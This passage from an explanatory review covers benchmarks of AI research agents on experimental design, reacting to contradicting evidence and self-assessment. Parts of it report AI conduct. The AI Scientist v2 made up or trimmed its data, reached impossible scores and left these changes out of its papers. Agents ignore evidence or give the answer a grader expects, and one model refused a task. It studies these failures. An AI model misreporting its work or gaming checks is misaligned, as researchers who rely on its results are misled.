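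In larger systems, models have trouble choosing interventions. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built simulated systems whose variables had random strings as names, and asked agents which variables directly affected an outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the exact set of direct causes in 14 of 15 systems when given results from experiments that changed one variable and held the other candidates fixed. With the same amount of data from experiments that let the other variables respond, it succeeded in only 9 of 15. In those experiments, a variable that affects the outcome only through another variable can look like a direct cause. When 13 models had to plan their own experiments, Liu and colleagues attributed 94.5% of the mistakes to the experimental design and the rest to how the models interpreted the results.

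## Designing experiments: controls, confounds and sample size

A good experiment would come out differently if the hypothesis were false. The tomato study fails this test as long as the fan stands by the window, because light could thicken the stems even if wind had no effect.

### What makes a design good

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists what a design has to specify, including the treatments, the controls, the number of replicates and how the experimenter allocates plants or patients to conditions. In the tomato study, the main safeguards would be:

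- **A negative control**, which should show no effect. The fan's motor warms the air, so a tray in a quiet corner is a poor choice. A tray beside a running fan, with a clear screen to block the wind, is better. This is a sham treatment, the equivalent of a placebo.
- **A positive control**, which should show the effect if the experiment works at all. Some trays could get wind around the clock. If even their stems stay thin, perhaps this variety doesn't respond to wind, and a failure of ten minutes a day would reveal little.
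- **Randomisation.** The biologist draws lots to decide which trays get wind. Light, soil and everything else then differ between the groups only by chance, including confounders that nobody thought of.
- **Blinding.** The person with the caliper doesn't know which trays got wind, so hopes about the result can't influence the measurements.

Replicates have to be independent. If one tray of 30 seedlings gets wind and another tray of 30 doesn't, the study has 60 seedlings but only one tray per condition, and bad compost in one tray could look like an effect of wind. Measuring more seedlings from the same two trays won't separate the two effects.

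*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that the right controls depend on the causal structure of the experiment and can't be worked out from the statistical form of the data. A model therefore can't get them from a template, and choosing them requires physical knowledge, such as the fact that fans give off heat.

### How many subjects are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often express the size as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. To compare two equal groups, each group needs about

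n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

subjects. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The formula follows from the random error in the difference between two averages, which is typically √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of passing the 5% threshold, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times that error.

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation requires 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 = 62.7, which rounds up to 63 subjects per group. An effect half that size requires about four times as many, or 251 per group.

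With only ten subjects per group, the typical error is 0.45 standard deviations, so a true effect of 0.5 is just 1.12 times the error. The result reaches the significance threshold of 1.96 only if chance adds another 0.84, which happens about one time in five. Studies that pass the threshold overstate the true effect by at least 75%, because passing requires an observed difference of at least 0.88 standard deviations.

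Early language models calculated sample sizes badly. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine* describes an evaluation in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 applied wrong formulas, chose wrong statistical tests and ignored expected dropout even when the prompt stated it. If a fifth of the subjects will drop out, a study that needs 63 per group should recruit 79. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that models consistently underestimated sample sizes in survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death.

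Current research agents can run the formula in code, so arithmetic should be less of a problem than choosing *d*. Suppose the biologist takes *d* from the earlier paper, which had four plants in wind and four without. With so few plants, the observed difference had to be at least about 1.4 standard deviations to be significant. If *d* is 1.4, the formula gives eight plants per group. If the true effect is 0.5, a study that small will miss it more than four times out of five.

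### What models leave out of a plan

*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write a complete experimental plan. Its benchmark, SCOPE, uses 300 machine-learning papers. A model receives a paper's task, related work and proposed method, and must design the experiments without seeing the original ones. The plan must cover the main experiments, further analyses and ablations (experiments that remove one component of the method at a time to see whether it matters). It must also name the datasets, metrics and baselines, which are the rival methods used for comparison.

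Baselines and ablations are the controls of machine learning. A new method that outperforms only outdated baselines might have done so even if its central idea were useless.

GPT-5.2 graded each of a plan's six parts from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the original paper's design. A part scored zero if it had a fatal flaw, such as an invented dataset. Plans averaged 14.8 out of 30, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best with 18.6. The models were better at proposing the kinds of experiment a paper should contain than at choosing what to run them on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.6 for further analyses but 2.0 for datasets, and all seven models averaged below 3 on each of datasets, baselines and metrics.

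With web search, five of the seven models scored about the same, while GPT-5.2's score fell from 18.2 to 16.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of fatal flaws rose from 8% to 14%. Making the models choose datasets and baselines in a separate first stage raised GPT-5.2's score to 20.5.

The grading probably exaggerates the weakness. Two good researchers could reasonably choose different datasets for the same method, and a grader who compares plans with the original design will tend to mark down a different choice. GPT-5.2 also graded its own plans. Human experts could show how much of the weakness is real by rating the plans without seeing the original design.

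### Approving weak designs

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a separate skill, judging someone else's design. A model extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results, from each of 1,099 submissions to the ICLR conference. Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. The reference labels came from the conference reviewers' soundness scores, with the middling cases left out.

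With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92% of the sound plans, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When a stricter prompt told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been among the more balanced judges with the ordinary prompt, rejected every plan with the stricter one.

The conference reviewers had read whole papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their scores for soundness. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans using the same information the models had. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound.

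The published scores also make it possible to work out how the researchers did against the reviewers' labels. They agreed on 260 of the 327 plans, or 80%:

| Judge | Approved, of 208 plans with low reviewer scores | Approved, of 119 with high reviewer scores |
|---|---|---|
| 12 researchers | 8% | 58% |
| 12 models, ordinary prompt (average) | 65% | 84% |
| 12 models, strict prompt (average) | 16% | 27% |
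| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary prompt | 46% | 83% |

A judge who approved plans at random would have the same approval rate in both columns. The researchers' rates differ by 50 percentage points, compared with 18 for the average model under the ordinary prompt and 11 under the strict one. Leniency therefore doesn't fully explain the models' poor judgment, because a stricter prompt changes how many plans they approve without helping them tell good from bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than average, with a difference of 38 points.

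The models easily detected blatant faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models evidently read the plans but have trouble detecting subtler faults. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better.

### Changing a laboratory protocol

Biologists usually design an experiment by adapting a published protocol, and one change can require others. For example, a researcher who switches to a different fluorescent dye may need a different microscope filter and has to check that the new dye's colour doesn't overlap with that of another dye already in the sample.

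*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks built from changes that scientists made to 96 published protocols and recorded on Benchling, a software platform for laboratories. Each task consists of a question and the published protocol, and the model can search the web before it answers. The score depends on weighted criteria based on what the scientist changed. At least two biologists with PhDs and bench experience reviewed every task and its criteria, but another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded the answers.

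Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The best of ten attempts by Opus 5 still earned only about three quarters of the credit. Models did fairly well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion but worse at troubleshooting and adaptation, where the answer often depended on an expert's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach, which is seldom published.

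Nobody tested the modified protocols in the lab, so a score of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of them would work. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks and didn't test human experts on them. An experienced biologist might score far below 100%, because the criteria follow one scientist's solution, which may have depended on the materials available at the time.

### A test with real outcomes

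All three benchmarks score opinions about designs, whereas *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores what happened when someone ran the experiments. The paper defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results. TasteVal gives the model the problem and measures experimental design and interpretation.

Jaffe and Sherburn's eight AI research tasks cover topics such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret to prevent contamination, but they published another that they didn't use. It supplies about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages. The researcher has to choose 500 million of them so that a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text as well as possible. A sensible first experiment gives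 every language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later experiments.

To separate judgment from programming skill, TasteVal divides the work:

1. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. It can't write or run experiment code.
2. A second agent, the Coder, implements the experiment and reports the results without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it returns a description that leaves out something important.
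3. The Researcher studies the report and its score on a validation set, then designs the next experiment.
4. The cycle continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a chip for AI computing, or 120 hours have passed in total.
5. The final score comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They used the same Coder and had the same budgets as the models, but had no AI help with design or interpretation. Before starting, each was paid to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt. This favored the experts, because the models' results are averages over six runs per task.

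### How the compute multiplier works

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. If the expert's run is weaker and reaches its final score after 40 hours of computing, and the model reaches that score in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model's run is weaker and reaches its final score after 40 hours, and the expert reaches that score in 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They average the multipliers with a geometric mean, first across the runs within each task and then across tasks.

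This comparison becomes less informative once a model passes the expert's best score, because nothing the model achieves after that counts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with the best runs of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into expert units.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers vary enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task from all the scores hardly changes its result. Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the best expert. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

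Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

### Why final scores show no such jump

Opus 5.5's final scores were only 1.14 times the best expert's, measured from a naive starting solution. Across all models, final scores doubled about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration.

These results are compatible because progress on such tasks slows down, and once it has, even a small gain in score takes many hours. Suppose doubling the compute raises a score by about 11%. A researcher whose score is 14% higher than the expert's at every stage will then reach the expert's final score with 2.3 times less compute.

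The same arithmetic may explain part of the acceleration. Weak models ended with scores that the experts had passed early, when the experts' scores were still rising quickly, so a better model's score matched only slightly more expert time. Recent models end with scores in the range where the experts improve slowly. If final scores keep doubling every 15 months in that range, the multiplier in this example doubles every two to three months without any sudden change in the models. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the recent doubling time gets longer when they cut the budget below 40 hours, as this explanation would predict.

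The multiplier is still useful to an AI company, because the supply of chips may limit its experiments. But the multiplier does not show that Opus 5.5 has 2.3 times an expert's insight.

### Is efficient optimisation taste?

One objection is that TasteVal rewards efficient tuning of a metric, whereas taste involves seeing what is worth measuring and having original ideas. The submissions give this objection some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Fable 5.0, classify 540 of them by originality. Most followed known recipes or combined published components, and some changed a component substantially, but none contained a structural component that was new to the literature.

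However, none of the experts' submissions did either. Of these, 72% combined published components and 20% followed a known recipe. Forty hours on a well-defined task may be a poor setting for invention, so the result doesn't show that the experts have more taste than the models.

In a second check, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring rule on four tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had both the validation data and the scoring rule. Still, a fall of about half suggests that a good part of the models' efficiency depends on someone else having defined success.

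The objection is strongest for explanation. A researcher who changes five things at once and gets a better score has succeeded at TasteVal without learning which change mattered. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The experts' habits were better suited to designing experiments that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false, even where the model got further with the same compute.

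TasteVal therefore measures something narrower than taste in the ordinary sense. But deciding what to try next based on the last result is part of designing experiments, and the best model now matches or beats strong specialists at it.

### When experiments are slow

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so each used less than two hours of computing on average. Scoring was precise and usually took under ten minutes, so a researcher working under these conditions can add a forgotten control the same afternoon.

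Laboratory experiments can be slow. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave novices 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Running 24 experiments of that length one after another would take almost four years.

A missing control can also be impossible to add later. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) describes a system that learned from an archive of experiments on xenobots, tiny living machines made of frog cells. The archive contains recordings of xenobots stimulated with pulses of different lengths, but none without a pulse. The system can predict how a xenobot's movement varies with pulse length, but it can't show what a pulse does compared with no pulse. Attempts to construct a substitute control from the existing recordings failed, so making that comparison requires new experiments.

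There are two reasons to expect some of the skill to carry over. Controls follow the same logic in experiments on training runs and on seedlings. TasteVal's results also don't depend on dozens of attempts. When Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the first ten hours of computing, enough for about six experiments, Opus 5.5 still had a multiplier of at least 2.

Living samples vary more than training runs, so Fable 5.1's tendency not to repeat experiments would do more damage in biology. Biological experiments also depend heavily on practical knowledge, and results on the protocol tasks suggest that models are weakest there. A direct test would have biologists and models design experiments for the same questions, and laboratory staff would run them without knowing who wrote each design. The test would be slow and expensive for the same reasons that good design matters so much in biology.

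A strict reviewer is also more useful when experiments are slow, because an unnecessary objection to a plan may take an hour to discuss, while a missed flaw may waste eight weeks. A model given a strict prompt like the one in SoundnessBench would reject too many sound plans to work as an automatic filter, but a biologist could read its objections and dismiss the bad ones.

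## Accepting results that contradict prior belief

Even a well-designed experiment can produce an anomaly, a result that would be improbable if the accepted account were true. The researcher then has to decide whether to doubt the result or the belief it contradicts. The tomato tray that grew thick stems without wind is an example of an anomaly.

### Noise, faults and discoveries

An anomaly can come from noise, a fault or a real discovery, and repeating the measurement helps to tell them apart:

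- Noise is ordinary variation. If each of 40 trays has a 5% chance of falling outside its expected range, about two will do so even though nothing unusual has happened. The effect usually disappears with a new batch of seedlings.
- A fault is a mistake in the equipment, the labels or the procedure. A miscalibrated caliper keeps giving strange readings until someone switches to another caliper.
- A discovery persists with new seedlings, another caliper and a different person doing the measuring.

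*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that automated systems preserve anomalies and delete a suspicious observation only for an explicit scientific reason. If the same anomaly keeps appearing in independent settings, it may justify a new research programme.

### When it is right to resist a surprise

Bayes' rule specifies how far a result should shift a belief:

new odds that the belief is false = old odds × likelihood ratio

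The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the result is if the belief is false than if it is true. Suppose a biologist is 99% sure that a tomato variety doesn't respond to wind, and then gets results that are each 20 times likelier if it does:

| Independent surprising results | Odds that the belief is false | Remaining confidence in the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 99% |
| 1 | 20 to 99 | 83% |
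| 2 | 400 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 99 | 1% |

A biologist can reasonably keep the belief after one surprising result, but after two the belief is more likely false than true. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) does this for familiar and unfamiliar physical laws. In the biologist's case, each surprising result adds about 3.0 to the evidence against the belief, and the total must exceed 4.6 to outweigh the prior.

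A second surprising result adds its full weight against a belief only if it is independent of the first. Suppose that if the belief is true, only a faulty caliper can produce the surprising reading, and one caliper in 20 is faulty. If the belief is false, the surprising reading always appears. The first such reading has a likelihood ratio of 20 and lowers confidence in the belief from 99% to 83%. Repeating the measurement with the same caliper leaves confidence at 83%, because a faulty caliper would repeat its error. If a different caliper gives the same reading, confidence falls to 20%.

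A researcher can therefore fail by never revising a belief, however much evidence accumulates against it, or by revising it without a good reason. For example, if a researcher is 99% confident in a belief, a result that is only twice as likely if the belief is false should lower that confidence to 98%, which is not enough to justify abandoning the belief.

### Data with the evidence removed or reversed

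When an agent already knows the expected answer, a correct answer doesn't show that it used the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of many cells. They compared each original dataset with three edited versions:

- The intact version has the cells and genes in a different order and new identifiers, but the same evidence.
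- The stripped version lacks the evidence for the correct answer. For example, the relevant gene may be missing.
- The reversed version supports a different option, for example because two genes have swapped measurements.

Zhang and Li chose a statistic for each question in advance and used it to confirm that every edit had worked. They also had to remove accidental clues. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file.

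Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, is the share of cases in which an agent meets all three of these conditions:

1. It answers correctly with the original data.
2. With the evidence removed, it changes its answer or states that the data don't support one.
3. With the evidence reversed, it switches to the option that the data now support.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
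|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but only 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because agents gave the same answer 98% of the time both when they reran the original data and when they received the intact version.

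Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer on stripped data without mentioning that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to state explicitly that data was missing, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

### The deleted gene

One benchmark question was which gene researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer was PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the files. Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full credit.

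This was a sensible answer in a forced choice, because the other three options are well-known markers of other cell types, and deleting a gene from a file doesn't change which gene the original researchers used. But full credit falsely suggests that the agent found the answer in the data.

Much of the trouble with stripped data comes from the answer format. The Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit on stripped data. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the agents chose it in 57% of runs on stripped data, and credit for the old answer fell to 31%. They never chose it on the original data.

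This option can't excuse the failures on reversed data, because those data do support an answer. Zhang and Li swapped the measurements for PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, and only 5 of 16 runs switched to PAX7. Bayes' rule partly justifies the other 11. The link between PECAM1 and endothelial cells is very well established and labelling mistakes happen, so a biologist would suspect a mistake in the file before doubting the link. In another reversed dataset, Sonnet 5 found that the gene RHO, which normally marks rods, was most active in the eye's cone cells. Sonnet concluded that the column was probably mislabelled and answered "rods".

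But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also accepted only 67% of biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, compared with 61% of reversals overall. If they had been weighing plausibility, they should have accepted the ordinary ones far more often.

### Why hiding the gene names helped

For ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so the agents could still do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

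With real names, the agents often answered from memory rather than from the data. Replacing the names with codes removed most of what they could remember, so even moderately strong evidence could decide the answer. But it also removed any reason to suspect a mislabelled column. The rise to 93% therefore shows that prior knowledge had been outweighing the data, but not that relying on it was always wrong.

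One of Zhang and Li's comparisons fits this explanation less well. Across all 18 questions, agents followed 62% of reversals when they had answered the question correctly without data, and 57% when they had not. If memory were the main obstacle, the first figure should have been lower than the second.

Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems with no well-known answer to recall. The agents' answers changed in the right way about as often as repeated runs agreed (53% and 47%), but few were accurate enough to pass. On one problem, Opus 5.5 reported a difference of 1.87 with the original data and −1.87 after the reversal. Its answer reversed exactly as the data did, but it scored zero both times because the true values were 2.40 and −2.40.

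### Evidence that agents gather and don't use

In Zhang and Li's test, the data contained the contradiction from the start, but in a longer investigation an agent forms its own hypotheses and later has to give some of them up. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific areas. In one task, the agent had to identify dissolved metal ions by adding reagents to a limited sample.

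A model read the records of some of these runs, called traces, and labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment. It then linked the steps that depended on one another. The resulting graphs showed that:

- 68% of traces contained evidence that the agent ignored
- 53% contained a claim that the agent never tested
- 71% contained no updated belief
- 26% contained a belief that the agent revised because a result had refuted it
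- 7% contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis

According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, these percentages come from 619 labelled tasks, and ignoring a single piece of evidence was enough for a task to count. An agent whose first hypothesis was correct may have had nothing to revise, so 26% is not the share of refutations that agents accepted. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflows (82% of traces), where they also performed best, so some of that evidence was probably unimportant. But they also ignored evidence in 60% of traces on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, where doing so is harder to excuse.

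The three tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, are all well behind the best models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced the labels. These matched human labels 95.7% of the time in a check of 25 traces, so labelling bias is probably a smaller concern than the age of the models.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses these results to argue that agents lack scientists' trained habit of asking, even about welcome results, what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong.

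Ríos-García and colleagues also concluded that better scaffolds alone, meaning the software that manages an agent's prompts and tools, can't fix the problem. Differences between scaffolds accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the models' reasoning ability. However, both of their scaffolds were simple loops that didn't track whether a hypothesis still fitted the evidence.

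Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, built a scaffold that compares every hypothesis with all the results so far, labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral, and has the agent review the whole record before it submits an answer. Without the scaffold, about a quarter of the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, came from keeping a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicted with it. The scaffold made such failures less common and, on a test about enzyme reactions, raised accuracy by up to 21% (relative) over the best competing method. A scaffold can therefore reduce the problem, even if Ríos-García and colleagues are right that the model matters more than the scaffold.

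### Surprises that nobody points out

In most tests, the agent is told that there is something to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead placed 12 models in a simulated room with balls, boxes and materials for building instruments, and asked them only to explore. In 14 versions of the room, one physical law differed from the real one. For example, two balls might rise when they came close together.

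GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. In one room, a force pushed the red ball north, but any push or throw paused the force for ten time steps. When the red ball unexpectedly started moving again, GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its original plan.

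To count as a discovery, a report had to state the exact law, including its conditions, and support it with experiments. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate support. GPT-6 Astra's reports nearly always had support but often did not give the full law. In one, it established that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance. Noticing the anomaly was only part of the difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded in just 28.6% of runs even when Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might differ and gave it a clue about the particular room.

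Yang and colleagues also included a room with ordinary physics, which tests for the opposite failure. The automated judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this room because they contained a false claim of an anomaly or an unsupported explanation. This rate is approximate because there were only 36 reports. DeepSeek Flash concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving before each push. The judge rejected none of GPT-6 Astra's three reports.

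Agents can also be too trusting of false results. *InquiTree* (2026) occasionally gave agents plausible but wrong experimental results and checked whether they immediately repeated the study. The agents tended to trust the results, much as models have been willing to trust a retracted paper. This is compatible with models' resistance to reversed gene data, since swapping PECAM1 contradicts a well-known fact, while a plausible false result doesn't contradict anything the agent remembers.

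### Memory or weak analysis

If memory were the only problem, agents would do badly only when they know a competing answer. *SciGame* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) tested models on classic scientific laws and on altered versions of them. Given four observations, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the exact formula for 65% of the classic laws but for none of the altered ones. The other eight models didn't recover any of the altered laws either.

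Two further results make stubbornness an unlikely explanation for most of this gap. When GPT-5.6 Sol received both candidate formulas and only had to identify the right one, it succeeded on 98% of the classic laws and 97% of the altered ones, so it readily accepted unfamiliar laws once they were written down. Its success also fell from 21% to 11% on laws from papers published after its reported training cutoff, which it probably had not memorised. The altered laws were probably harder to find, because many contained extra transformations or interactions and only four observations were available.

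Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, examined memory more directly. They first checked which of 118 published formulas each of 14 models could write down without seeing any data. They then added new terms to the formulas, and the models had to recover the altered laws by choosing measurements in a simulator. The models found the published part 92% of the time for formulas that all of them knew, and 61% of the time for formulas that none of them knew. They found the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they knew the published one.

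Memory thus helped models find the familiar part of a law but had no visible effect on whether they found the whole law. It might still have made the new terms harder to find, if the head start on the familiar part offset that harm. The best model, GPT-6, recovered 42% of the complete laws, and 39% of those whose published form no model could recall, which suggests that better analysis makes a large difference.

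In some runs, the agent chose a familiar law over its own analysis. Chauhan gave a Claude agent simulated data in which drag grew with speed to the power of 1.6. The agent's own fit gave 1.54, but it chose the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because it was simpler. That choice had some merit, since the simple law still predicted new motion accurately enough to pass the test. When the simulation altered gravity, the agent rejected Newton's inverse-square law in four of five runs and found the correct exponent of about 2.3. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, too few to reliably estimate how often either outcome occurs.

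An agent can also become attached to its own hypothesis. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving after four rounds of experiments, but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving its explanations through 16 rounds, and it solved half the worlds within five attempts.

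In a particle-physics example in *Position* (2026), an agent correctly rejected a false belief that the researchers had planted. Later in the same run, it chose a measurement for telling particles apart and defended it with three claims that its tables contradicted. Memory of textbooks can't easily explain this, because the tables came from the agent's own analysis.

### Training for the expected answer

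Training may also teach models to give the answer that a grader expects. Reinforcement learning often rewards matching a reference answer, and a model can produce that answer from memory. Zhang and Li's results show how such a reward could go wrong. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge other agents' work on reversed data, using the original answer as its reference. When one run followed the data and another didn't, the judge scored the first higher only about 12% of the time. This rose to about 83% when they told the judge to mark down answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support.

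A developer who used the first version of that judge for training would reward models for ignoring surprises. The agents' behaviour on stripped data also looks like exam technique, since many reported missing evidence only when the answer sheet let them. But people also guess in multiple-choice exams, and these experiments don't separate the effect of rewards from that of knowing the textbook answer. A developer could separate the two by running the reversed-data test on the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

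## Assessing one's own research results

Before reporting a result, a researcher has to decide whether it is real, whether the work behind it is finished and whether it is worth reporting. Referees face similar questions, but the researcher also knows which analyses failed and which measurements never took place. That knowledge should make self-assessment easier than refereeing, if the researcher uses it.

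Suppose the biologist finds no significant difference in the tomato stems after ten minutes of wind a day. Concluding that wind has no effect would be overclaiming, because the study may have been too small to detect one. If the biologist measured 19 other traits and reported only the one that came out significant, that would be selective reporting. Lenient checking means accepting a weak test of whether the work is sound or complete, such as confirming that every row of the spreadsheet has a measurement without noticing that two trays are missing.

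### The best of 20 comparisons

If wind affects none of the 20 traits, each comparison still has a 5% chance of passing the usual threshold for significance. When the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 5 comparisons the chance is 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%. Correlations between the traits lower these figures somewhat.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 lowers the chance of any false finding to about 5%. But the correction only works if the researcher counts every comparison, including those left out of the paper.

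Research agents sometimes correct for multiple comparisons without being asked. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines this partly with 100 datasets with no real effect. In one group of 49 runs, the agent corrected for 18 comparisons in 40 runs and made no correction in the other 9. Which comparisons an agent corrects for depends partly on chance, so a second run of the same agent may apply a different correction.

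An agent can also try many versions of a single comparison. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told Agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods but could choose whom to include and which other factors to adjust for. Agent A found a significant association (p = 0.0006) and Agent B found none (p = 0.855).

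The two agents' estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. Agent A estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood. Agent B's 95% interval ran from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, so the analysis it settled on was too imprecise to rule out the effect that Agent A reported. Both agents had orders to reach a particular result, so the experiment shows how easily agents can do so but does not measure how often they do it unprompted.

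### Choices that the paper doesn't show

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for hidden pitfalls in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate research from idea to finished paper. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training: learning a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. Machine-learning researchers usually fit a method on a training set, choose between versions on a validation set, and use a separate test set once, for the final score.

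Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the method during development. To detect it, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests leakage. Neither of the two systems they tested had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 scored above the expected maximum in 5 of 20 runs, three times with a perfect score, after using only part of the supplied data or making up its own. Its papers sometimes didn't mention these changes to the data.

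Metric misuse means choosing whichever measure makes the result look best. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures and arranged the errors so that one gave a lower score. They found no sign that the systems favoured the measure with the higher score, but the choice was often arbitrary. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, including the ten where it gave the lower score.

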